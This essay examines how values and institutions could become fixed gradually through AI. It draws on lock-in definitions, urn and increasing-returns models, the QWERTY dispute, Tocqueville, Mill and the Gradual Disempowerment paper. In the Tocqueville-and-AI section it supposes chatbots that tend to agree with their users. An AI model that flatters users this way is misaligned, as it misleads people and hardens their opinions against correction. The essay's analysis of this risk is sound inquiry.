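# How values and institutions could become fixed gradually, without a deciding choice, through AI

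## What lock-in is, and how it can happen without a deciding choice

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean a large and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of society, such as its form of government or the standing of a religion, will turn out in the long run. Value lock-in is lock-in of the values of those with the power to shape society. Much of the writing deals with deliberate lock-in, which a person or group intends and carries out. For example, a regime might use very capable AI to make its own values permanent. Gradual lock-in would instead result from many small steps that make change less and less likely, though no single step decides the outcome and no one takes any of them in order to fix it. In 1840, Alexis de Tocqueville feared something similar for democratic societies. The worry has returned because AI systems now supply a good deal of the information,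 advice and wording that people use to form opinions and institutions use to reach decisions.

The values of a whole civilisation could become fixed without anyone deciding to fix them. Economists have studied a more modest version of this idea since the 1980s, and the arithmetic behind it is fairly simple.

### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines whether artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human) would make extremely stable institutions feasible. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if the feature's long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability. Human extinction meets this definition. So would a future in which independent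 groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global coordination became permanently infeasible. That could happen without anyone wanting coordination to end.

Their definition of global value lock-in has the same structure. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterward, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller subset of those values, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside that subset. The definition also includes lock-in that eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

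The uncertainty in Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition is that of a hypothetical "hyper-informed observer" who has watched millions of civilisations like ours and still treats things like the weather or the exact DNA of future people as random. They prefer this to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition in *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation's future almost impossible to change. Whether a change is "impossible" depends on who is trying to make it. If a society builds guardians that dislike a certain change, the guardians may be physically able to make it and still never do so. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their own definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is now unlikely to change its mind.

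The philosopher William MacAskill discusses their definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He thinks it is the best available, but also that it shows why "lock-in" is an awkward term. The word suggests a state from which there is no escape, but some of the scenarios he most wants the concept to cover are ones in which people with power shape society a certain way and keep doing so. They could change their views and alter the society, but they won't. Defining a locked-in state as one that persists does not work well either, because a society might settle into an endless cycle of boom and bust, or might change its government many times after an early event has largely determined where it will end up. There is also no clear boundary between lock-in and lesser effects, because the definition does not specify how much uncertainty is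 "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

MacAskill prefers to speak of persistent path-dependence. An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. To matter in his sense, an effect must also last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and change the expected value of the future. Lock-in then becomes a matter of degree, roughly a large amount of predictable path dependence. He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This estimate is a personal judgement, not based on a model, but framing the claim in terms of variance is useful because changes in variance can be followed step by step.

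### What "no deciding choice" can mean

The claim that lock-in might happen without a deciding choice can mean at least three different things, and an example of one is often poor evidence for another.

Lock-in without a deciding choice can mean that *nobody decides* the outcome. The economist W. Brian Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each driver picks a side for one journey. As more drivers happen to choose the left, the left becomes the better choice for the next driver. Before long everyone drives there, although nobody chose a side for the whole island. Similarly, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that the world's values might stabilise by default once technology had stopped advancing, people had stopped dying, and AI systems could serve any goal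 easily and equally well.

"Without a deciding choice" can mean that nobody intends the result, even though somebody makes a choice that turns out to matter. According to the economic historian Douglas Puffert's survey *Path Dependence*, George Stephenson had worked on coal tramways near Newcastle whose rails lay 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He used the same gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for other builders. More than half of the world's railway routes now have that gauge. If Stephenson's rivals had won the contract, the line would have had a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. But he was continuing his usual practice on one railway and had no plan for the rest of the world.

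Or they can mean that *no single moment* determines the result, even if somebody wants it very much. A ruling group might first make itself secure for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise describe actors who try to make society stable all along and grow more confident in their values over centuries, so that there may be no "sharp point" at which value lock-in happens.

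Gradual lock-in in the full sense needs all three. It is the hardest case to picture because no one is responsible for it and it has no date. A standard toy model from probability theory shows that lock-in can meet the definition without a specific event, even though the phrase "particular time" might seem to require one.

### The Pólya urn

The economic historian Paul David used the Pólya urn in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) to explain path-dependent sequences, in which remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each ball can stand for a voice in a conversation, where a newcomer hears one voice at random, comes to agree with it, and then joins in.

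The share of red balls always settles at some long-run value. Before the first draw, that value is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 0.29. This uncertainty shrinks as draws accumulate. The table follows one possible history in which seven draws in ten are red.

| Draws so far | Red draws | Expected long-run red share | Standard deviation | Change in expected share if the next draw is red / blue |
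|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | +17 / −17 percentage points |
| 10 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.13 | +2.6 / −5.1 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.045 | +0.3 / −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.014 | +0.03 / −0.07 |

After 1,000 draws, almost all of the remaining probability lies between a red share of 0.67 and one of 0.73. At the start, 0.1 and 0.9 were live possibilities. That is notable uncertainty before and a much smaller set of possibilities afterwards, as the definition asks. Yet no draw did it. Draw 101 moves the expected share by less than one percentage point whichever colour comes up, and no later draw can move it by a full point either. Even the first draw, the most influential of all, only brings the standard deviation down from 0.29 to 0.24. (In terms of variance, the first draw removes exactly a third. MacAskill's guess about the present century is therefore a guess that it will matter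 about as much as one opening draw from the urn, with most of the settling still to come.)

Early draws matter more because the urn is small when they happen. One extra ball makes up a third of an urn of three, but less than a hundredth of an urn of 103. The process favours neither colour, since at every stage the next draw leaves each colour's share unchanged on average. Only the amount by which a draw can change the shares gets smaller. By draw 500 the rule is the same as it was at draw 5, nobody is in charge, and either colour can still be drawn, yet the outcome has become very hard to shift.

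The same sequence of colours could come from tossing a coin whose bias somebody had picked at random beforehand, with every bias equally likely. Any given run of reds and blues is equally probable in both cases. But the coin's long-run share of each colour is set before the first toss, while the urn's is created by the draws. Someone who sees only the colours therefore cannot tell a society whose long-run outcome is still open from one whose outcome was fixed from the start and is only now becoming visible. The hyper-informed observer of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman can, because that observer would know the coin's bias, whereas draws from the urn would be random even to them. Only the urn is a case of lock-in, since with the coin this observer has no uncertainty to lose.

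The urn model also leaves out a great deal, since no ball ever leaves, changes colour or arrives from outside. Suppose instead that one in ten new balls came from outside, with its colour decided by a fair coin toss. The red share would then drift back toward a half whatever the early draws had been, and their influence would eventually disappear. But the drift would be slow, with each tenfold increase in the number of draws closing only about a fifth of the remaining gap. Whether a small inflow of new ideas frees a society from the effects of its past could likewise depend on whether one looks after a thousand draws or a billion.

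### When one option takes everything

In the ordinary urn, both colours can survive, and a society that ended up permanently 70 per cent red might still be tolerable for blues. The outcome looks worse if popularity itself brings a strong enough advantage. David reports that in a generalised urn with unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share goes to 100 per cent with probability one, and nobody can be sure beforehand which colour.

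Arthur modeled how this could happen in a market, first in his 1983 working paper and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes one permanent choice. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people adopt it.

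Puffert gives a numerical example. At the outset, technology A is worth 10 and technology B is worth 8 to people who prefer A, and the values are reversed for people who prefer B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. While the two are close, people follow their own tastes, and the lead goes up and down like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses. But once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, it is worth more than B even to people who prefer B, so everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. The same happens if B gets that far ahead. Mathematicians call this a random walk with absorbing barriers. The lead eventually reaches one of the two barriers, and the technology that is ahead then stays ahead.

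With these numbers, and with ties going to each person's own favourite, the market locks in after 441 adopters on average. Each adopter before that point shifts A's chance of final victory by one part in 42, or about 2.4 percentage points. The last adopter before lock-in has no more influence than the first, and later adopters have no effect on the result. The outcome in Arthur's model therefore becomes certain at a specific moment, and a historian with perfect records could identify the customer whose purchase made it certain. But that customer was only buying what suited them, and nobody decided or intended the outcome.

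Arthur points out that an observer who knew everybody's preferences and how each technology improves still could not predict which technology would win. After lock-in, a small tax or subsidy has no effect, because the gap it would have to close keeps growing. The winner also need not be the better option. In a variant that Puffert reproduces, every adopter has the same tastes. Option A is worth 10 at the outset and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while option B is worth 4 and gains 3. Each newcomer chooses A because it is worth at least 10 and B is worth only 4. If the early adopters had all chosen B, it would have been worth as much after thirty adoptions as A is after thirty, and increasingly more after that.

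This kind of lock-in depends on returns that keep increasing. If returns diminish, so that popularity makes a technology more expensive or worse, the effects of random arrivals average out and the technologies end up with equal market shares. If the gains from popularity level off, both technologies may survive. It is unclear which of these patterns opinions and institutions follow. A view might gain force as more people hold it, or it might become stale. David offered a single story about typewriters, and called it an open empirical question how much of the world is path-dependent.

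### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard layout grew out of the work of Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The typebars, the metal bars that carried the letters, tended to jam, and he spent years rearranging the keys to prevent it. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. There can't have been many more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival machines without typebars soon offered a layout with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which were enough to spell over 70 per cent of English words.

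According to David, touch typing tipped the balance toward QWERTY. It appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted from the start to Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines they could find typists for, and typists learned the layout they could find machines for. Altering a machine was cheaper than retraining a typist, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too. David stresses that the larger system of makers, buyers, typists and schools "was nobody's design". He concluded that competition had led the industry to standardize too early on "the wrong system". He based this on claims made for the Dvorak keyboard, a layout from the 1930s, and particularly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

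Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) examined that evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* and found virtually nothing to support the view that QWERTY is inferior. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, though he also reports an estimate of about 10 per cent from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Galbraith and Kay (2025) note in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that August Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, conducted and wrote the Navy's 1944 study himself, and stood to gain from licensing his layout. After a US government trial with 20 typists, the lead researcher reported in 1956 that he could not justify a switch. The critics clearly have the stronger case on the narrow question of whether the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard.

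Liebowitz and Margolis also made a broader argument in *Typing Errors* (1996), written for the magazine *Reason*. They granted that the past influences the future but rejected the much stronger claim that it traps people in choices that no longer suit them. In their view, a worse outcome shows that something went wrong only if someone could have foreseen it and undoing it would be worth the cost, and they doubted that anyone had found such a case. If B in Arthur's example really is better, its maker can sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for such mistakes in laboratory markets in 2009. As Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts, they found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product, although those participants did not have decades of training to unlearn.

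Britain's coal wagons are a harder case for the critics. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking their small size in 1915. Puffert cites the historian Scott's estimate that larger, modern wagons under railway control would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. Yet the small wagons stayed in use until after the Second World War, even though everyone involved could have seen the problem for decades. Collieries and other traders owned many of them, regulation protected the owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The problem was fixed quickly once the state had nationalised both the railways and the collieries.

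Galbraith and Kay dispute the QWERTY story on different grounds. They argue that the layout was no accident, because it kept letters that often occur together off neighbouring typebars. A search of a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain found 146 places where QWERTY risked a jam of this kind, against 2,358 for Dvorak's layout. They add that QWERTY still dominates even though anyone can now remap a computer keyboard in software. The search shows that QWERTY suited its first machine very well, but this does not clearly rule out path dependence. The layout has outlasted that type of machine, which Remington stopped making in 1915, and remapping removes the cost of new hardware but not the effort of relearning, which David thought decisive. Kay, writing alone in *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), had taken similar search experiments as strong support for David and Arthur.

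The dispute over efficiency is partly irrelevant to gradual lock-in, which is defined by a fall in uncertainty. Uncertainty about keyboards and railway gauges clearly did fall, for well over a century in each case. That is still very short compared with the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind, and nothing in the economics shows that such effects last that long. The dispute does matter to whether people will notice a bad outcome and get out of it. The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe need somebody who can tell that the alternative is better and who stands to profit from moving others to it. Keyboards can at least be compared by typing speed, but a society has no comparable measure for its moral views, and people will tend to judge rival views by the ones they already hold. On the other hand, no stock of old machines holds values in place, and a person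 can change her mind overnight without buying anything.

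## Tocqueville's argument that democratic societies could stop changing

Alexis de Tocqueville thought that people in a society of equals would rarely change their minds about anything important, even though they were free to. He was a French aristocrat and magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, and his *Democracy in America* came out in two parts, in 1835 and 1840. By "democracy" he often meant a kind of society more than a form of government, one with "equality of conditions": no hereditary ranks, a great many small property owners, and fortunes that people could make and lose. In a chapter of the 1840 part, "Why Great Revolutions Will Become More Rare", he argued that such a society would tend towards stability, although it was commonly expected to be permanently unsettled.

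Tocqueville knew that this argument would sound perverse. In his working notes, printed in Eduardo Nolla's critical edition of *Democracy in America*, he plans to lead the reader to it by "an imperceptible curve". He would begin by claiming that democracies are less revolutionary than people suppose, and only later admit his fear that they might not be revolutionary enough. He also reminds himself to say that he is describing "a final and remote state" and not the France of 1838, which was still in transition.

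### Property and the fear of upheaval

Tocqueville says that nearly all great revolutions were made either to establish inequality or to destroy it. A society in which everyone has something to keep and little to take from others has therefore lost the main reason for revolution. Some people are still poor, but they are a minority and no law keeps them poor. Rich families rise out of the crowd and fall back into it, so there is no fixed class to plunder. Between the rich and the poor is a vast group of people who own enough to want order but not enough to be envied.

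Tocqueville thinks people of moderate wealth are the most afraid of loss. The poor suffer more from what they lack than they enjoy what they have, and the very rich get used to their money. A shopkeeper has worked for her savings and is still close enough to poverty to fear it. Equality also draws people into trade and manufacturing, where wealth is easier to seize or destroy. A landowner who loses his rents in a revolution can hope to keep the land, but a merchant may lose everything. People who are always planning to get a little richer also tend to put off politics.

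Tocqueville expects that people in democratic societies won't follow a revolutionary leader, though they won't fight him and may even applaud him. The leader fails "not because he is conquered, but because he is alone".

A democratic society that stopped changing its fundamentals would still make many small changes. Americans constantly amended their laws but left the most basic ones alone, above all the laws of property. Tocqueville wrote in his notes that equality leads people into continual small changes and away from great ones. He added that many of the small movements people take for progress are not progress.

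### How opinions settle

Fear of losing property explains why people avoid revolutions, but not why they keep their beliefs. Tocqueville noticed in America that general principles in religion, morals and politics hardly varied, however much everything else did. He gives several reasons for this, not all of which support the same conclusion.

One reason Tocqueville gives is that equals don't defer to each other. They have had the same schooling, lead similar lives and see each other close up, so nobody looks like a natural guide. He thought great and rapid changes of opinion had owed less to reasoning than to "the authority of a name". An innovator in an aristocracy needed to win over only a few powerful people, whom the rest followed, whereas in a democracy he must convince each person separately. Tocqueville suggests that Luther might have found it harder to change Europe without princes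 in his audience.

Suppose a new doctrine has a 40 per cent chance of persuading anyone who hears it. If three princes decide by majority whether to adopt it, it wins about 35 per cent of the time. If a thousand citizens each decide independently, its chance of winning a majority is less than one in a billion. Dispersing influence therefore makes the result depend much less on chance, which is one way for a society's future to become more predictable. But a doctrine with a 60 per cent chance of persuading each person would almost certainly win a majority of the thousand citizens. So dispersed influence produces stability only if most people tend to reject new ideas, and Tocqueville needs a further reason to think they do.

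Part of Tocqueville's answer is that people in democratic societies are too absorbed in their work to have much time for ideas with no direct bearing on it. Even when they come to doubt an opinion, they keep it because replacing it would take too much effort. They hold it, he says, "not as certain, but as established". Even widespread doubt therefore doesn't produce change by itself.

The other part of the argument concerns the majority and relies on an earlier chapter about the sources of belief. Tocqueville argues that people who refuse to take any one neighbour's word will readily take the word of all their neighbours together, because if everyone has equal means of judging, the truth is probably on the side of the greater number. The majority supplies individuals with "ready-made opinions" and spares them the work of forming their own.

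That inference is sound if the many people judged separately. But if most of them took the opinion on trust, as Tocqueville says they do, a thousand believers may be little better evidence than one. The belief can then perpetuate itself, much as a colour does in the Pólya urn.

Social pressure also discourages dissent. An aristocrat who disagreed with most of his countrymen could withdraw to his own circle for support, but a citizen among equals has no such refuge. Tocqueville thinks public disapproval is enough to change this citizen's mind without any law. When most people tell him he is wrong, he doubts his own strength and then begins to doubt whether he is right. The majority, Tocqueville writes, "do not need to constrain him – they convince him". He insists that this influence comes from equality itself, and that a majority would keep much of it even if it lost political power.

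Some dissenters keep quiet without being convinced. Tocqueville describes an opinion whose believers abandon it one by one, without public argument, until only a minority still hold it. Its opponents say nothing or confide only in each other, so for a long time none of them realises that they are now the majority. Fear of this "empty phantom" of public opinion still limits what people say. Social scientists now use the term "preference falsification" for publicly professing views that one does not privately hold.

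Tocqueville ends with the fear that people might come to regard every new theory as a danger and every social improvement as a step towards revolution, until they refuse to move at all. They would still be active, but their minds would go back and forth without producing new ideas, and humanity, "though in continual motion", would "cease to advance".

In a note for the head of the chapter, Tocqueville wrote that revolutions would be less frequent, less violent and less sudden than readers believed, and that society might "perhaps" become stationary. He thought this claim was neither too strong nor too weak. Much of the chapter is therefore about slower change, with a complete stop as a further possibility. Slow change differs from lock-in, because a society that changes slowly but in an unpredictable direction could still end up anywhere, given a few thousand years.

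### The mild despotism

Near the end of the 1840 part, Tocqueville turns to a different danger, the kind of despotism democratic nations have to fear. Roman emperors could take a man's property or life, but their violence fell on relatively few people and left most daily life alone. The power he has in mind would be milder and would reach everyone. He calls it "tutelary", meaning that it stands over citizens as a guardian over a ward, and compares it to a parent who wants the children never to grow up. It would see to people's security and pleasures, manage their main concerns and direct their industry. It would also cover society with "small complicated rules, minute and uniform", which seldom force people to act but constantly stop them from acting.

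Tocqueville thought elections wouldn't prevent this. Citizens want both to be led and to be free, so they elect their guardians and console themselves with having chosen them. Every so often they leave their dependence to pick a new master, then return to it. He thought obedience in small things did more damage than obedience in great ones, because it comes up every day and everyone feels it. People who never decide anything for themselves slowly lose the ability to do so, including the ability to choose good rulers.

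In a footnote, Tocqueville describes one way the state can grow without anyone planning it. Most citizens agree that the state should keep out of private business, but each wants it to make an exception for some project of his own. A mill owner, for example, might object to government meddling and still ask for a tariff on foreign cloth. Because many people want different exceptions at the same time, the state's sphere expands in every direction, even though each of them wishes to limit it. The central power is also permanent in a way that private people are not, and this alone makes a democratic government grow over time.

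The tutelary state exercises power through offices, staff and rules. Opinion can settle without any administration, because the majority itself can hold people to its opinions and no official decides what the public will think. Either condition could in principle exist without the other, since a tutelary state could run people's affairs and still leave them free in their beliefs about religion or morals.

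Tocqueville argues that the fear of upheaval that makes small owners avoid revolutions also makes them hand further rights to the central power, because it seems to be the only thing that can protect them. Their busy private lives leave them little time for public business, so they leave that to the state as well. As equals, they resent taking orders from a neighbour, but they don't mind obeying a government that stands above all of them alike. He thinks one political opinion has already become fixed. The French parties of his day disagreed about who should hold power, but they all agreed that the government should be single, uniform and constantly active. This settled opinion and the growth of administration directly support each other.

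The political theorist Dimitrios Halikias traces the same link to people's dislike of personal hierarchy. Democrats have abolished visible masters, but they accept discipline from public opinion, the tutelary state and the market, none of which looks like a master. This reading makes good sense of the two chapters together and explains why the process would be hard to resist, since people would have no one in particular to resent.

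### His remedies

Tocqueville rejected any return to aristocracy and sought democratic substitutes for what had once limited central power. Nobles used to run much of local administration without owing their positions to the king. Citizens could take over part of that work by serving temporarily on local bodies, and elected officials would be as independent of the government as hereditary ones had been. A single citizen is weak, but a political, commercial, scientific or literary association can be as hard to oppress as a great lord.

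In Tocqueville's account, the press and the courts protect people who stand alone. Someone whom the government mistreats has no powerful relations to call on, but he can appeal to the whole nation in print. Courts must hear even the humblest complainant, and they deal with small particulars, where a tutelary government interferes most. Tocqueville also defended legal forms, the procedures that impatient people dislike because they cause delay. He thought the delay useful because it restrains the strong and gives the weak time to assess their situation.

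These remedies suit the problem of administration better than the problem of opinion. Local office gives people practice in deciding things, and courts can stop an official, but neither gives anyone a reason to question what the majority believes. A free press ought to help. In a line he cut from the chapter on revolutions, Tocqueville wrote that without it the mind of a democratic nation falls asleep. Yet he argues in the same chapter that writings and speeches can hardly talk a democratic majority out of an idea, and that only experience can, sometimes after several repetitions.

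The remedies also take continual effort. Tocqueville thought that democratic government would naturally centralise, and that people would always have to build local liberty deliberately. But he said he would not have written the book if he had thought servitude inevitable, and he expected people's dislike of regulation to give each generation new means of defending itself.

### The revolution of 1848 and the American Civil War

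In February 1848, less than eight years after the chapter on revolutions appeared, Parisians overthrew the French monarchy. Tocqueville wrote a foreword for a new edition in which he claimed not to be surprised, and he quoted what he had said in 1835 about the irresistible advance of equality. The quotation supports his claim, but it is about democracy replacing an older order, while the 1840 chapter is about what happens once democracy has settled in. To defend the chapter, he needs the distinction in his notes between a transition and a final state. France in 1848 could reasonably be called transitional, since it was a monarchy in which only a small minority of men could vote. But he offers no way to tell when a transition has ended, so one could explain away almost any revolution on the same grounds.

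The aftermath of the 1848 revolution fits Tocqueville's argument better, because people in a country with many small property owners took fright and gave power to one man. In December 1848, an electorate newly expanded to all adult men, most of them from the countryside, chose Napoleon's nephew Louis-Napoleon as president by a huge margin. Three years later he seized full power, and voters endorsed him in a plebiscite.

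The 1848 foreword is much less accurate about America. It describes the United States as the most stable country in the world, where property was safer than anywhere else and there were not even riots. Thirteen years later the Civil War began. Tocqueville should have known about the riots, since his own manuscript mentions crowds committing "horrible excesses" against Black people and over slavery. But he had written in the 1840 chapter that any great American revolution would come from the presence of Black people in the country, that is, from inequality of conditions. He was right about this, since the war ended slavery and killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

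Tocqueville was right about the exception, but it weakens his theory. If the exception was large enough to tear the country apart, then equality of conditions never described the whole of the society he used as his model. The Civil War also counts against his claim that fear of losing property makes people avoid upheaval. Slaveholders were among the richest people in America, and they led their states out of the Union because they feared losing their property in human beings.

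His claim about the stability of opinion has a mixed record too. American women won the vote nationally in 1920, after some seventy years of campaigning. The change was slow, as he would have predicted, but the campaigners relied mostly on speaking and writing, which he thought could hardly move a democratic majority.

Tocqueville complicates his own argument by allowing that once a majority does change its opinion, it can bring about sudden and strange revolutions in what people think. His account of silent dissent helps explain why. If most people have privately stopped believing something but each thinks he is alone, a small public event might be enough to show them otherwise, and the opinion can then collapse abruptly. Until that happens, their silence makes the opinion look permanent. An outside observer would underestimate how uncertain the future was, and could mistake a consensus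 that few people still believed in for lock-in.

Tocqueville did not expect the tutelary state to last in the form he described. It combined free elections at the top with absolute administration everywhere else, and he called such a constitution a "short-lived monster". He thought the vices of the rulers and the incompetence of the people would soon ruin it, and the nation would then either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. In his notes he says that the second outcome, equality combined with autocracy, would produce the most immobile society that Europe had yet seen. So the society he thought most likely to stop changing was one that had already lost its elections, and his lasting worry about democracies was perhaps about what they might turn into.

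### Mill's reply

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill admired the book and corresponded with Tocqueville. He reviewed its second part in *M. de Tocqueville on Democracy in America* (1840). Mill accepted much of what Tocqueville described but thought he had mistaken the cause. He argued that equality of conditions was only one feature of modern commercial civilisation, and that Tocqueville had attributed the effects of the whole civilisation to it.

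Mill used two comparisons to argue that the traits Tocqueville attributed to equality went with commerce instead. The French settlers of Lower Canada were at least as equal as the Americans but had little commerce, and they showed little of the Americans' restless desire to get ahead. Commercial Britain still had an aristocracy and enormous differences of wealth, yet its middle class had most of the American traits, good and bad.

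The method is good, although two cases are few and they differ in other ways. The French Canadians, for example, were Catholics under British rule, and either fact could have affected how they lived. But Mill's correction changes what one should worry about. He thought the danger came from any single group becoming so dominant that it imposed its character on everyone else, and in his time that group was the commercial middle class. He therefore wanted to keep other groups, such as farmers, scholars and people with leisure, strong enough to counterbalance it. He was also more hopeful than Tocqueville that democracies could correct themselves.

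By the time he wrote *On Liberty* (1859), Mill had become gloomier about public opinion. In its third chapter he uses China as a warning. The Chinese, he says, had been fortunate in their early customs and had found excellent ways to teach everyone their best wisdom and to give office to those who had absorbed most of it. Yet instead of leading the world, in his view, they had stood still for thousands of years because they had succeeded in making everyone alike. Europe, he argues, had kept improving because its peoples, classes and individuals differed so much and followed so many separate paths. He fears that public opinion is now making Europeans alike too, without the deliberate organisation that schools and the state had provided in China.

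Mill's argument depends mostly on that last comparison, and he gives little support for it. A state that examines candidates on a fixed body of texts has people whose job is to keep the texts fixed, but nobody has the job of keeping public opinion fixed, so it can drift. Mill partly concedes this when he says that European conformity would still allow change, provided that everyone changed together, as they do with fashions in dress. This is close to Tocqueville's description of a society that moves without advancing, but it leaves open whether such a society would be stuck or merely uniform.

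Mill's account of China is also weak support for his argument. He never went there, and *John Stuart Mill and China* (Xiao, 2019) shows that his explanation for China's stagnation changed over time. He first attributed it to a preference for pleasure over accumulation, and only later to rigid tradition and autocratic institutions. The earlier explanation fits poorly with his 1840 review, which criticized modern society for being too devoted to accumulation. Mill's argument needs imperial China to have been more static than he had evidence for, though whether it was as static as he believed is a question for historians.

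### Tocqueville and AI

Several recent writers have applied Tocqueville to AI, mostly through his idea of the tutelary power. The Cosmos Institute ran an essay contest on the subject that drew more than 250 entries. According to the institute's *Tocqueville and Technology*, both winners answered a question about how his concerns had "migrated from institutions to algorithms", and whether AI fulfils or transforms the fear of perpetual childhood. The question assumes that the concerns have migrated. Another of the institute's essays, *Greatness and the Machine*, connects AI with both the tutelary power and the tyranny of the majority. It suggests that AI could bring about the decline he feared in a fraction of the time, in individuals as well as in whole societies. These arguments rest on resemblance, so they are only as good as the match between the steps Tocqueville described and the way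 people actually use AI.

Tocqueville's point about busy people is the part of his argument that applies most easily to AI. In his account, citizens took ready-made opinions from the majority because forming their own took too long. A chatbot supplies a ready-made opinion on almost any subject in seconds, in answer to the exact question asked. People accept it for the same reason as in 1840, and it saves them more effort.

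Tocqueville thought that equals would refuse to be led by one of themselves but would trust something impersonal that stood above them all. His argument also applies to AI, in a changed form. People don't see an AI system as one of their equals, so they can take its advice without hurting their pride. It also learned from the writing of a vast number of people, so a user might well take its answer for the general view, even if it isn't.

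But Tocqueville's point about Luther may no longer hold. He expected opinions to be stable partly because an innovator had to convince each person separately, and no one had the time. A company whose AI system talks with millions of people can reach each of them separately at very little cost, which removes one of his obstacles to rapid change. The few people who decide how the system answers would also be somewhat like the princes of Luther's day, because a change in their views could affect what a great many others hear. Large shifts of opinion might therefore be more likely than he supposed, and more dependent on a handful of decisions.

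Tocqueville's account of majority pressure may also fit AI poorly. That pressure worked through loneliness and the fear of disapproval, and a private conversation with a machine involves much less of either. A person can try out an unpopular view on a chatbot without a neighbour hearing of it. If the system tends to agree with its users, it might even give ordinary citizens what Tocqueville thought only aristocrats had, a small circle that supports them against the majority. Each person's opinions would then become harder to change, even if the public as a whole agreed on nothing. Tocqueville's argument can't establish how far AI systems make people's opinions more alike, which has to be measured.

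The tutelary power is a single authority imposing uniform rules, so it resembles AI in government more closely than AI assistants, which people choose from several competing companies and which give different users different advice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence through many incremental steps, describes a state in which AI systems have replaced human labour in much of administration, security and justice. It might have less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections would continue and politicians would still nominally decide, but they would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In Tocqueville's account, citizens lose the habit of self-government while their officials keep it, but in this state the officials could lose it too.

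His assumption about property may not hold after such a change. The people who kept his society from changing had something to lose because they worked and traded, and the state depended on what they produced. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if ordinary people contributed less in taxes, a government would lose less by reducing their power. People who had lost their livelihoods might also have less reason to fear a revolution, but it would be harder for them to carry one out.

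Some writers have tried to bring his remedies up to date. *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on his faith in associations to propose that civil society groups help design the tests by which governments judge AI agents before using them in areas such as foreign policy and public services. This would give citizens some practice in overseeing the agents, as local office once gave them practice in overseeing government. But testing an agent is specialised work, and far fewer people could take part in it than could once sit on a jury or a town committee. *The Semantic Press*, a short essay submitted to the Cosmos Institute's prize, observes that the press is now, by his standards, freer than he could have imagined, with millions of people publishing to the whole world. His remedy also required the nation to listen to an injured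 citizen, however, and Tocqueville already thought it very hard to get the attention of a busy people.

AI might most affect Tocqueville's prediction that the tutelary state would not last. He expected it to fail because citizens who had forgotten how to govern themselves would choose bad rulers, making the government incompetent too. A government that ran on capable AI systems might stay competent even as its citizens became less able to govern themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a state might detect and block challenges to its authority long before they developed, which would also make it harder for silent dissenters to discover how many they were.

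## The feedback loop between AI systems and their users' beliefs

Tocqueville described citizens who took their opinions from the majority, which was made up of other citizens doing the same. A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, could become central to a similar loop. The model is trained on what people write, people learn from its answers, and its developers then train the next version partly on what those people have written since.

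### Value-lock and retraining

In 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned of "value-lock" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an older version of the worry that did not involve a feedback loop. A model learns from a fixed set of past text, while social movements keep changing how people think and talk. If people rely on the model, it keeps older and less inclusive ways of understanding in use. The Black Lives Matter movement, for example, led people to write more articles about shootings of Black people, and a model trained on earlier text would have missed those articles.

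Retraining a model on newer text, the obvious remedy for value-lock, carries over some of the old model's views if that model influenced the people who wrote the text. Those views enter the new model's training data as though they were fresh human opinion.

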